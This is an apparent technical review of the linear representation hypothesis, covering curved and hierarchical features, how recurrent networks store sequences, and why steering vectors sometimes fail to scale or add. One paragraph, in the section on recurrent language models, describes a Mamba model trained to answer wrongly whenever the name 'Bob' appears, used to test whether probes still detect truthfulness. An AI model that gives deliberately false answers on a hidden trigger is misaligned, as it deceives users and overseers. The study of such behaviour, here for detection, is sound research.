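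In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in open models of around 100 billion parameters and found one in most of them. In the best cases, the decoded positions were typically off by 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. A sphere needs three dimensions, and they believe this is the first known irreducible curved feature that is more than a simple curve. Accurate decoding does not by itself show that the models use the map.

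The word "manifold" calls for some caution. Bhalla and colleagues call it partly convention and "partly hope", and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* criticises some work for applying it to statistics about neighbouring points without measuring any curvature.

### Features that one-step readers miss

Some features may have directions that a one-step reader cannot separate. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, studied this for hierarchies, in which a general concept such as "bird" has more specific ones beneath it. They assume that directions at different levels are at right angles to each other, while directions at the same level may overlap.

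For example, let "bird" have the direction (0, 0, 1), and let three species have directions in the remaining plane:

- robin: (1, 0, 0)
- sparrow: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- finch: (0.8, −0.6, 0)

A text about a robin, with the value 2 for bird and 1 for robin, is represented as (1, 0, 2). Its dot products with the four directions are 2 for bird, 1 for robin and 0.8 for each of the two absent species. No other linear probe would be exact either, as with French, question and city.

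Reading in steps solves the problem. The reader finds the strongest match, bird, and subtracts its contribution, which leaves (1, 0, 0). The strongest match is now robin, and subtracting it leaves nothing, so sparrow and finch are not detected. Costa and colleagues built an autoencoder that works this way. Each step uses only dot products, but the remainder depends on which direction matched best, so the procedure is nonlinear.

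One test of the stepwise autoencoder used artificial data with 20 concepts, nine of which belonged under three of the others. Two standard autoencoders mixed the specific concepts with their parents. A third, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts under the same parent. The stepwise autoencoder recovered both the levels and these relations, as long as the sibling concepts did not overlap too much. On four image models, it also explained more of the variation than the standard designs with the same number of active features. That doesn't establish that these models contain such hierarchies, since a more powerful autoencoder could explain more variation for other reasons.

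### Several dimensions, still linear

Olah replied to an early version of Engels and colleagues' paper in the 2024 note for Anthropic. A feature with several dimensions can still satisfy scaling and addition, as the earlier example of a circle of days illustrated. The circle is then a continuous family of directions, one for each value. A probe or steering vector for Tuesday works as before because it uses only one of those directions.

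Engels and colleagues accept this. In the published version they call their features linear because each occupies a small linear subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Their data also fit Olah's picture quite well. The direction of greatest variation in their clusters usually corresponded to the feature's intensity, so the circles are slices through something like a cone. When they moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle, the angle still determined the day.

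A single direction also can't represent both a number and how strongly the text suggests it, because a feature along that direction varies only in length. A weak 40 would look the same as a strong 20. On a curve, the angle can represent the number and the length can represent the strength. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length as the model's confidence in its count.

The claim that every feature is represented by a single direction is false. Days, months, numbers in addition and character counts are solid counterexamples, because changing the curved representation changed the models' behavior. But none of them contradicts scaling or addition, and few of the experiments tested either property. Modell and colleagues' formula assumes both. Bhalla and colleagues' version assumes addition but doesn't restrict how a vector changes with the feature's strength, and they don't claim that real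 networks satisfy it. A counterexample to scaling would look more like the magnitude-based codes reported in trained recurrent networks.

The reply does not rule out hierarchical features as a counterexample, but the reason is different. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that activation vectors may still be sums of directions, but hierarchical features cannot be read from those vectors linearly. The reply also does not affect Smith's point about tacit knowledge, which concerns things that a network may not store as a feature of any shape.

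The reply makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Any 150 vectors fit in a subspace of 150 dimensions, so saying that a feature occupies a subspace means little unless the subspace is small. It is informative that character counts fit in six dimensions because there are many more counts than dimensions.

The proof for recurrent networks extends to features that have an angle as well as a strength. Suppose a lone input with strength r and angle θ enters a two-neuron network as r (cos θ, sin θ). For any fixed angle, r factors out of the ReLU at every step, so the network's state a given number of steps after the input always lies along the same ray. But ReLU sets every vector with two negative entries to zero, so after one step the network can no longer distinguish the angles in that quarter of the circle.

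## Whether trained recurrent networks use directions

The proof for rare inputs holds for any weights, so it doesn't show what training produces once inputs overlap. Two studies of trained recurrent networks seem to give conflicting results. Sharma and colleagues trained ReLU networks that hold inputs along neatly arranged directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained gated networks, the smallest of which encoded a token's position in a sequence by the length of a vector instead of its direction. The studies differ in input rarity, network design and network size, and any of these could explain the conflict.

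### What the loss rewards

Sharma and colleagues trained their networks on the k-delay task, where the correct output is the input from k steps earlier. If a_s is again what an input of 1 adds to the output s steps later, a linear network's expected squared error at each step after the first k is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task error | p ν (a_k − 1)² | penalises an output of the wrong size at the right time |
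| Projection interference | p ν Σ_{s≠k} a_s² | penalises any output at the wrong time |
| Composition interference | p² μ² Σ_{s≠s′} a_s a_s′ | penalises pairs of inputs that push the output the same way |
| Mean correction | −2 p² μ² Σ_{s≠k} a_s | rewards a positive output at the wrong time |

Here μ is the mean of the non-zero inputs and ν is the mean of their squares. This is the same loss as in the argument about the spectral radius, with the terms grouped differently. The mean correction arises because the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so both they and the target have a positive average. A network without a bias can match the target's average only by letting inputs affect the output at the wrong times. If the output has a bias, the correction disappears.

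The sparser the inputs, the larger pν is relative to p²μ². If the non-zero inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, pν is 4.4 times as large as p²μ² when 30% of inputs are non-zero, and 133 times as large when 1% are. When non-zero inputs are rare, how a network handles two at once matters very little.

The formula closely matched the measured loss throughout training of a two-neuron linear network on the 3-delay task. Early in training, the directions for all ages lined up with the readout vector w_y. They then separated in order of age and formed a shrinking spiral. To check that a spiral is the best solution, Sharma and colleagues trained networks on a grid of 90,000 constrained recurrent matrices for each of six combinations of delay and sparsity. In all six cases, a shrinking spiral gave the lowest loss.

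### A half-space free of interference

A ReLU on the output sets negative readings to zero, so a lone input causes no interference if its vector lies in the half of the space opposite w_y. Sharma and colleagues call this half the interference-free space. A network can keep the input's vector there until the output is due, then turn it towards w_y.

For example, take a delay of 2 and a W_h that turns each vector by 135 degrees and shortens it to 35% of its length. Let w_y point along the direction for age 2, with its length chosen so that a_2 = 1. An input of 1 then has these effects on the output:

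| Age of the input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 0 | −2.02 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.03 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Without the ReLU, the reading at age 1 alone would add about 4 to the squared error, which is much worse than never outputting anything. With the ReLU, the total error is about 0.001.

The arrangement fails when inputs are close together in time. If two inputs of 1 arrive on successive steps, the newer one contributes −2.02 at the step when the network should output the older one. The sum is −1.02, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network never outputs the older input. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this kind of cancellation is why networks trained on dense inputs make little use of the half-space.

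For networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU output, the table gives the total angle through which an input's vector turns between the input's arrival and its output, followed by the spectral radius. Each entry comes from the best of 100 two-neuron networks.

| Delay k | p = 1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79°, 0.67 | 274°, 0.56 | 268°, 0.46 | 273°, 0.35 |
| 3 | 82°, 0.76 | 269°, 0.56 | 270°, 0.47 | 270°, 0.43 |
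| 5 | 86°, 0.84 | 797°, 0.90 | 257°, 0.76 | 232°, 0.48 |
| 7 | 94°, 0.89 | 107°, 0.91 | 265°, 0.87 | 248°, 0.76 |

On dense inputs, the vectors stay within a cone of about 90 degrees. On rare inputs, they turn through about 270 degrees, so a new input starts perpendicular to w_y, rotates through the harmless half, and ends aligned with w_y. In a finer sweep for a delay of 7, with 1,000 networks at each of 200 sparsity levels, the angle jumped sharply between the two arrangements instead of widening gradually. There are exceptions, such as the 797 degrees in the table, more than two full turns.

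The spectral radius falls as inputs become rarer. Sharma and colleagues think this is because sparse inputs interfere less, so the network doesn't need such long vectors for the output to outweigh the interference. The radius rises with the delay because the network must keep each input from fading for longer before outputting it.

All of these networks have linear recurrence, so their hidden states satisfy scaling and addition exactly at every value of p. The jump is a change from one arrangement of directions to another. It isn't evidence that sparsity makes a network start using directions.

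### ReLU in the recurrence

When the recurrence also includes ReLU, a network can turn different vectors by different angles. On the 5-delay task with p = 0.01, the best two-neuron networks kept every input not yet due for output in the harmless half-space, with only the output direction outside it. Once an input had been output, the next step could make both its entries negative, and ReLU then set both to zero. This sharp forgetting could replace the spectral radius in the proof.

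Sharma and colleagues calculated each direction w_s from the trained weights by following a single input, rather than fitting directions to the hidden states that arise when several inputs are present. The experiment therefore shows how training arranges the directions that the theorem guarantees, but not how well those directions describe the network's states on ordinary sequences.

Many networks also did not learn the arrangement. Of 1,000 ReLU networks per setting, 27% to 31% met a rough criterion for it at a delay of 2, and 8% to 16% did at delays of 5 and 7. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training networks with only two neurons, which Elhage and colleagues had also encountered. The reported geometry comes from the most successful networks, and a typical training run may produce a different one.

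### More features or a longer memory

When each input has several features, a network has to choose between remembering more of them and remembering for longer. Sharma and colleagues gave two-neuron ReLU networks five features of slightly decreasing importance. A feature that must survive for k steps needs k + 1 directions, one for each age:

| Delay k | Features kept | Directions used |
|---|---|---|
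| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |

With no delay, the task is the one that Elhage and colleagues studied, and the five features form the same pentagon. As the delay grows, the network drops whole features instead of storing each one for a shorter time, because a feature that fades even one step too early doesn't reduce the loss at all. In these examples the two neurons never held more than six directions, and keeping two features at a delay of 3 would have required eight.

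The pattern continued in larger networks. With ten features and a delay of 2, a network with two neurons kept two features, one with five neurons kept more with some interference, and one with ten neurons kept all ten with almost no interference, using 30 directions in ten dimensions.

Sharma and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks with 100 hidden units on 75 features, again with a delay of 2, giving 225 combinations of feature and age. In every network, the average dot product between the readout vectors and the directions that should not affect the output was negative, as the half-space account predicts. In the networks with the lowest loss, the average for the directions that should affect the output was also positive. In some networks this second average was negative, and those networks performed badly, probably because ReLU blocks the training signal for negative values. These failures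 disappeared when the researchers switched to leaky ReLU.

With 75 readouts and 75 features, each age has 5,625 dot products. The reported averages were only slightly below zero, but many individual directions could still interfere, because positive and negative dot products cancel in an average.

In the least conclusive experiment, the network received inputs until a cue and then had to repeat the sequence. The cue came after a random delay of up to ten steps. Two neurons are too few to do this well, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading much into the results. In many of the best networks, an input's vector stayed on one line and got shorter over time, so its length partly encoded when the input had arrived. Some networks with linear recurrence and very sparse inputs again arranged five features in a pentagon.

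### Position stored as magnitude

Csordás and colleagues found a much clearer case of a network that uses length to encode position. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common recurrent design, to read up to nine tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, the network received each token it had just produced as its next input. A GRU computes its new hidden state as

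h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t−1} + z_t u_t

where u_t is a candidate state and z_t holds the neurons' gates. An open gate, near 1, admits new information, and a closed one, near 0, preserves the old.

In networks with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. Each token therefore entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues built a toy version in which each scale is 0.4 times the last. Suppose there are only two tokens, A with the vector (1, 0) and B with the vector (0, 1). The sequence B, A, A becomes

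(0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (0.56, 1).

The second entry is larger, so the network outputs B. It then receives that B as input and subtracts (0, 1), leaving (0.56, 0). The first entry, which belongs to A, is now larger, so the network outputs A and subtracts 0.4 × (1, 0). The remaining (0.16, 0) gives the last A. Apart from rounding, this works for sequences of any length, because the current token's weight is always larger than the combined weight of the later ones. For a current weight of 1, the later weights 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … add up to only 0.67. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

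A linear probe can read only the outermost layer. In sequences of three tokens, the first entry of the state takes these values:

| Sequence | BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.56 |

The two entries always add up to 1.56, so a linear classifier can only set a threshold on the first entry. A threshold of 0.8 identifies the first token, but no threshold identifies the third token, because it alternates between B and A along the row.

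This toy code passes the addition test, because the state is the sum of one vector for each token in its place. It fails the linear reading test. The scaling test doesn't apply, since a token is either present or absent, but the code couldn't represent a token's strength anyway, because multiplying the vector for "A in third place" by 2.5 gives the vector for "A in second place". Chen and Olah's one-neuron code, in which three values stood for three unrelated features, had the same limitation.

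### Testing the layered code

Csordás and colleagues tested which code the trained networks used by changing the networks' hidden states and checking whether the networks then produced the intended sequence. They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position and swapped its contents with those from another sequence. They then tried subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens, which a network that receives its last token as input could use to look up the next one. Their third method, designed for the layered code, subtracted one token's vector and added another's at a scale that depended on the position. The table shows how often each method succeeded and the accuracy of a linear probe for the whole sequence.

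| Neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the sequence correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap by position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap by adjacent pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled replacement | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

Scaled replacement was the only method that worked in the smallest networks, and its accuracy there dropped to 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that adapt the scale to the position. But it also worked in networks with 1,024 neurons, where position subspaces explain everything, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses the layered code. The failure of the other methods is just as important. A small nonlinear network trained to read the entire sequence at once from 64 neurons succeeded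 only 4% of the time, while a probe that removed tokens one at a time reached 97%.

Csordás and colleagues attribute the effect of size to the number of directions each code needs. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 neurons can hold at right angles, whereas the layered code needs only 30 directions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 64 neurons were enough for a linear code when they retrained the networks without feeding each output back as an input. Accuracy rose to 100%, a linear probe read the whole sequence 89% of the time, and swapping adjacent pairs worked 95% of the time. The 64-neuron networks learned the layered code only with feedback, which made it possible to peel off tokens.

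The layered code also suits only tasks that retrieve items in order. A network that had to output the fifth token first would have to remove four others to reach it. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether such codes occur in models trained on realistic tasks.

### Neither condition of the proof holds

These networks don't contradict the theorem, because they don't meet its conditions. The theorem requires the memory window to contain a single non-zero value. Any particular token is fairly rare, appearing at one step in 30, but every step has some token until the sequence ends, so the window can contain nine non-zero values. GRUs are also not positively homogeneous, since they have biases, gates and a tanh.

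The theorem wouldn't rule out a layered code even if both conditions held, because it allows a network to use the same direction for every age. The single neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.8 did this, and the shrinking lines in Sharma and colleagues' random-delay networks are similar.

The larger GRUs received the same dense inputs through the same kind of gates as the smaller ones, yet they stored positions in separate linear subspaces. A recurrent network can therefore develop a linear code without rare inputs.

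### Sums of symbols and positions

More evidence that gated networks can have orderly states comes from a method called DISCOVER. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used it to test whether a network's state for a list has the form

W (f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b

Each f is a vector for a symbol, each r is a vector for a position, and f ⊗ r is the table of all products of their entries. The matrix W and the constant b turn the sum of these tables into a vector the size of the network's state. Researchers choose how to label the positions, then fit f, r, W and b to the states of a trained network.

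In the main example, ten GRUs learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. McCoy and colleagues replaced each network's state with the fitted formula's approximation of it and let the network continue from there. When the labels gave each letter's distance from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the correct output at least 99.98% of the time. Labels that counted only from the end worked nearly as well, but labels that counted only from the start did badly, which makes sense because the networks had to output the last letter first. A formula that ignored order also failed.

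The result also held for copying and for a task that alternates letters from the two ends, and for feed-forward networks and transformers as well as GRUs. The average success rate was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and network, and 97.3% in the other. The number of fitted parameters doesn't explain these rates, because a scheme with 729 position labels, based on neighbouring letters, did worse than the two-ended scheme with 21.

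*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* repeated the test on plain recurrent networks and two gated designs, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 256 neurons. The fitted states accounted for about 94% of the variation in the real states and gave the correct output 99.97% of the time on average, so the remaining 6% evidently mattered little to the output.

These fits are good evidence for addition. If the formula holds, changing the first letter from Q to V shifts the state by the same vector whatever the other letters are, as long as the list's length stays the same. Linear recurrence always has this property, because each input adds a vector that depends only on the input and how many steps ago it arrived. The GRUs are nonlinear, so their design doesn't guarantee it.

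A good fit is weaker evidence that each position has its own directions, because the formula also covers the layered code. If each position vector is a single number, such as 1, 0.4 or 0.16, then f ⊗ r is f at that scale, which gives the layered code. McCoy and colleagues point out that a linear map can recover every symbol exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, but these numbers are not. *A Unifying Perspective* reports that linear probes were nearly perfect on the plain recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs, although the formula fitted well overall. Those networks also had enough neurons to give each combination of symbol and position its own direction, with 256 neurons for 120 combinations. Csordás and colleagues found the layered code in networks with several times as many combinations as neurons.

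McCoy and colleagues caution that a fit shows only that the formula contains the information the network uses. The network may use a simpler set of position labels than the one researchers chose, and the fit doesn't explain how the network computes its states.

### Recurrent language models

All of these networks learned artificial tasks. The first broad test of interpretability methods on recurrent language models was encouraging but didn't cover how they store information over time. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied steering vectors and linear probes to the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. It had little effect on sycophancy in either model.

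The probing experiment used a Mamba model trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could still identify the correct answers when the name appeared. On harder questions, the best methods ranked a correct statement above an incorrect one more than 70% of the time. This matched the transformer's result, so linear probes seem to read truthfulness about as easily in Mamba as in the transformer.

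But most of these experiments used the activations that pass from layer to layer, not the recurrent state, which carries information from token to token. Paulo and colleagues also steered the state. Adding the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" made RWKV write its story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the activations together had less effect than the sum of steering each alone. The researchers measured changes in behaviour, and the activations feed into the state, so this result doesn't contradict the addition property.

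Newer recurrent layers have a matrix as their state, and the way they update it comes close to guaranteeing linear storage. In Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses, the update is

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Each token writes the matrix k_t v_tᵀ into the state S_t, and α_t and β_t act as gates. The gates and the vectors k_t and v_t don't depend on the layer's own state, so for a given text, everything already in the state goes through the same linear operations. Doubling an earlier write doubles what remains of it later, and the remains of different writes add up, however dense the text is. The architecture doesn't determine whether a single write corresponds to a feature that people would recognise.

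Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, looked for such features with a sparse autoencoder whose directions have the same form as the model's writes. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in a small Qwen3.5 model, replacing the model's own write with the autoencoder's best match kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. The figure was 88.1% in a Mamba-2 model. Young also derived a formula for how much a small added write should change the score of a later word. The formula multiplies the intervening gates by two dot products, so the predicted change is proportional to the size of the write. It explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects for a typical feature, which supports scaling, at least for small changes.

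Doing better than no write at all is a weak test. In two of the three layers tested, the replacement undid less than a third of the damage from deletion, measured by the median change in the model's predictions. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start reproduced under 1% of its individual directions, so they are very unlikely to be the model's own set of features. Replacement did no better than chance in a larger Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, and the formula failed on Mamba-2.

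*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that a small Mamba model has highly structured superposition of a kind specific to that architecture. It compared an autoencoder with 12,288 directions for Mamba with one of 32,768 for a transformer, and it acknowledges that the difference in size could affect the comparison. It studied the activations between layers, not the recurrent state. Barez and colleagues still say that research on transformers has not addressed how recurrent states store information or whether they use superposition.

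### Separating sparsity, design and size

Sharma and colleagues varied sparsity and size but never used gated networks. Csordás and colleagues varied size but kept the inputs dense. A single experiment could vary sparsity, size and gating on the same task.

A suitable task would be the repeat task with gaps. Each of nine steps would contain a token with probability p and a zero input otherwise, and the network would have to reproduce the tokens and gaps in order. Researchers could lower p from 1, the value in Csordás and colleagues' experiments, to about 0.005, where the theorem bounds the chance of a coincidence in a nine-step window at 0.001. At each value of p, they would train ReLU networks without biases, ReLU networks with biases, and GRUs, with 48 to 1,024 neurons. They would need to run every combination with and without feedback, because feedback alone changed the code in the 64-neuron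 GRUs.

Each token should have a strength that the network must reproduce, so that the scaling test has something to vary. This would also make the layered code harder to use, because length can't easily represent both strength and position. Even small GRUs might then switch to separate directions on dense inputs.

After training, every network would be tested on the same inputs, whatever value of p it was trained with. These would be lone tokens at several strengths, pairs of tokens, and full sequences. Untrained networks would need to be tested too, because a ReLU network without biases passes the scaling test on lone tokens with any weights. Accuracy on pairs would need to be reported separately. At p = 0.005, about 98% of the sequences that contain any token contain only one, so a network might fail on pairs simply because it was rarely trained on them.

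If small GRUs switched from a layered code to separate directions as p fell, with everything else fixed, sparsity would promote linear codes in networks the theorem doesn't cover. If they kept the layered code at every p while ReLU networks of the same size did not, the gates would be the more likely cause of the layered code. If both kinds of network used separate directions at every p whenever they had enough neurons, size would matter most.

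## Whether directions scale and add inside language models

Csordás and colleagues found a length-based code in small networks trained on a single artificial task, so a defender of the hypothesis could set those networks aside. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the hypothesis in common language models. Hewitt trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours when scaled to four different lengths, and a pair of steering vectors whose sum produces a behaviour unrelated to that of either vector. The note concludes that people working on interpretability and safety should not rely on the hypothesis.

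These experiments test how a model responds when someone changes its activations, whereas scaling and addition, as defined earlier, describe the activations the model itself produces when a feature is present. Garg and colleagues' conditions for storing and reading features also don't cover what later layers do with them. A model could represent its features linearly and still respond to them nonlinearly, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

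### Four behaviours from one direction

Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors that make answers suited to the task more likely, with a penalty for moving the model's predictions too far from the original ones. For negative sentiment, one of the four tasks, a typical prompt asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and steering succeeds if another language model judges the answer to be negative. In the first experiment, the same vector v had to work for all four tasks, each with its own coefficient. Adding α_1 v steered for the first task alone, α_2 v for the second alone, and so on.

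If the log-odds of each behaviour changed in proportion to the length of the added vector, a behaviour that became more likely at the smallest coefficient would become even more likely at the other three, and all four behaviours would appear together at the largest. At least three of the four must therefore respond in some other way. This argument fails for behaviours that exclude one another, because the most likely behaviour can change even when every score is a linear function of length, as Chen and Olah's one-neuron code showed. But a negative text can also show many other behaviours, so mutual exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole result.

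A transformer's design gives little reason to expect a proportional response. In an earlier note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt grants that the residual stream is a sum of what each layer adds to it. But adding a vector at one layer changes what every later layer adds, because those layers contain nonlinear neurons and rescale activations to a standard size.

Rescaling alone can stop the effect of steering from being proportional to the length of the steering vector. Suppose a layer rescales every activation vector to length 1 before using it. If the activation vector is (1, 0) and steering adds α (0, 1), then for α = 1, 2 and 4 the second entry after rescaling is 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97, while the first is 0.71, 0.45 and 0.24. A longer steering vector mainly turns the activation vector further. This fits a result in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm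 Decomposition* (2026), where restoring the steered activations to their original length made little difference to the model's behaviour.

Even so, measured responses can be close to proportional. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements that fit a persona, such as a narcissist. They varied the length m of a steering vector, made from differences between average activations, and the number N of examples of the persona in the prompt. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona amounts to

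b + a m + c N^(1−τ)

where b, a, c and τ are fitted constants. Its predictions for steering lengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Steering therefore shifted the log-odds in proportion to the vector's length, and its effect added to that of the examples.

The formula also explains abrupt changes in behaviour. If the log-odds rise steadily from −3 to 3, the probability jumps from 5% to 95%, so a sudden switch is not evidence against scaling. Hewitt's result is harder to explain because the behaviours disappear again as the vector gets longer. The two results are compatible, since Bigelow and colleagues tracked one behaviour for each vector and would not have noticed an unrelated one appearing.

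*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures the nonlinearity through the second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. Steering along the most sharply curved directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, with failure rates of 53 to 100%. This would not happen if the log-odds of the behaviour were linear in the vector, because an ordinary log loss would then curve only along the direction that steers best. Removing the sharply curved directions from an ordinary difference-of-means vector shortened it by less than 3% in typical settings, but reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of four. So even a vector built from averages of real activations can have a small component to which the model responds erratically.

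### Sums of steering vectors

In Hewitt's other experiment, v_1 steers for one task and v_2 for another, but v_1 + v_2 steers selectively for an unrelated third. This looks like a plain failure of addition, yet success rates alone can't establish it. In the following invented example, the effects on the log-odds add exactly:

| Vector added | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
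| None | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| v_1 | 3 | −15 | −2 |
| v_2 | −15 | 3 | −2 |
| v_1 + v_2 | −6 | −6 | 2 |

Here v_1 produces behaviour 1 about 95% of the time and behaviour 3 only 12% of the time. The sum produces behaviour 3 about 88% of the time and the other two almost never. Each vector pushes the model part of the way towards behaviour 3, and their effects on the first two behaviours cancel. A vector can therefore steer well for a behaviour without being that feature's vector. Ruling out this explanation would require showing that v_1 and v_2 separately raise the log-odds of behaviour 3 by much less than their sum does. The four-length experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't allow this kind of alternative explanation.

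Ordinary steering vectors also combine badly, but often because of interference, which arises even when vectors add perfectly. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic one. If all four had length 1, adding the first pair would give each tone only 0.55 of its intended strength, and adding the second pair would give each 1.46. The vectors also differ in length, so one trait can dominate another.

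*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compares ways of steering for a language and one of 14 behaviours together. Adding separate difference vectors scored 49.6% on average over nine models, and *ORBIT*'s method, which rotates activations instead, scored 48.2%. Plain prompting reached 72.4%. The paper's own method reached 78.3% when it handled the attributes sequentially and 82.5% when it trained for them jointly. Joint training accounts for about four points of the 33-point gain over simple addition. Most of the gain presumably comes from better steering for each attribute, which would not be evidence against directions adding.

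Combinations can also partly succeed. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes steering a model to a different country and a different kind of fact at the same time. This mostly worked, but steering from the language of China to the capital of Nigeria produced "Lagos" instead of "Abuja". Lagos is a major city in the correct country, but not its capital.

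Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain why steering is unreliable while still assuming that concept vectors add. They assume that each concept has a fixed direction but that these directions overlap. Each text then needs its own mixture of concept vectors to express a given concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many texts differs from that ideal mixture, and this error can help with one text and hinder with another. They prove that the size of the error can be estimated from difference vectors, but that whether it will help cannot. Their experiments on 100 concepts are consistent with this explanation.

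They present it as a correction to the linear representation hypothesis, which they take to mean that independent concepts must have directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues' version never required that. The theory shows that erratic steering is weak evidence against addition, but the theory is also compatible with almost any outcome on a single text.

### What counts as natural

An obvious objection to Hewitt's vectors is that optimisation may have pushed the activations into regions that no real text would produce. A steering vector for an 8-billion-parameter model contains thousands of numbers that training can adjust to exploit any quirk in the later layers. The model's response in such regions might be poor evidence of the features it uses to process and generate real text.

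Hewitt expected this and sees no reason to consider other steering vectors more natural. Vectors from gradient descent steer better and damage the text less. Averages of activations are odd too. For example, if the seven days of the week are arranged on a circle, their average is the centre, which represents no day. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" formally and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

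It is fair to demand a definition of "natural", because without one the word could mean "whatever behaves linearly", and nothing could refute the hypothesis. The argument from performance is weaker, since a vector might steer well because training found a response that ordinary text never triggers.

How researchers obtain a vector affects how well it works. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests whether vectors can make models report, say, a blue triangle where the image showed a red square, without disturbing a third object. Vectors from average activations succeeded 78% of the time in Qwen and 75% in Gemma, while plain probe vectors never succeeded. The paper infers that the models combine colour and shape by addition. But each combination of colour and shape had its own vector, so the results don't show that "red" plus "square" gives "red square".

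One formal definition of naturalness already existed. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the probabilities it gave to each possible answer and fitted a curve through the averages. The distance between two lists of probabilities p and q is

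−log Σ √(p_i q_i)

The distance between two lists is zero when they are identical. An even split between Tuesday and Friday is 0.35 away from certainty about Tuesday. A steered output counts as natural if it is close to the curve of unsteered outputs.

They then moved the activations from the average for one answer to the average for another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the activations. The table gives the average distance from natural outputs along the way:

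| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Along the curve, the answer moved smoothly through the days in between. On the straight path it jumped, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

By this standard, steering in a straight line between averages of real activations is itself unnatural, at least for curved features, which supports Hewitt's reply. But the standard is based on outputs, and Hewitt's training penalty keeps outputs close to the model's usual ones. So a vector could meet the standard while producing activations unlike any that occur in practice.

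Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found followed the activation curve fairly well for days, months and letters, with R² between 0.75 and 0.78, but less well for ages, at 0.47. For straight lines, R² was between 0.23 and 0.42. This suggests that natural outputs come from natural activations. However, the search covered only the 32 dimensions along which real activations vary most, so it could not have found vectors outside those dimensions that produce the same outputs, as Hewitt's vectors may do.

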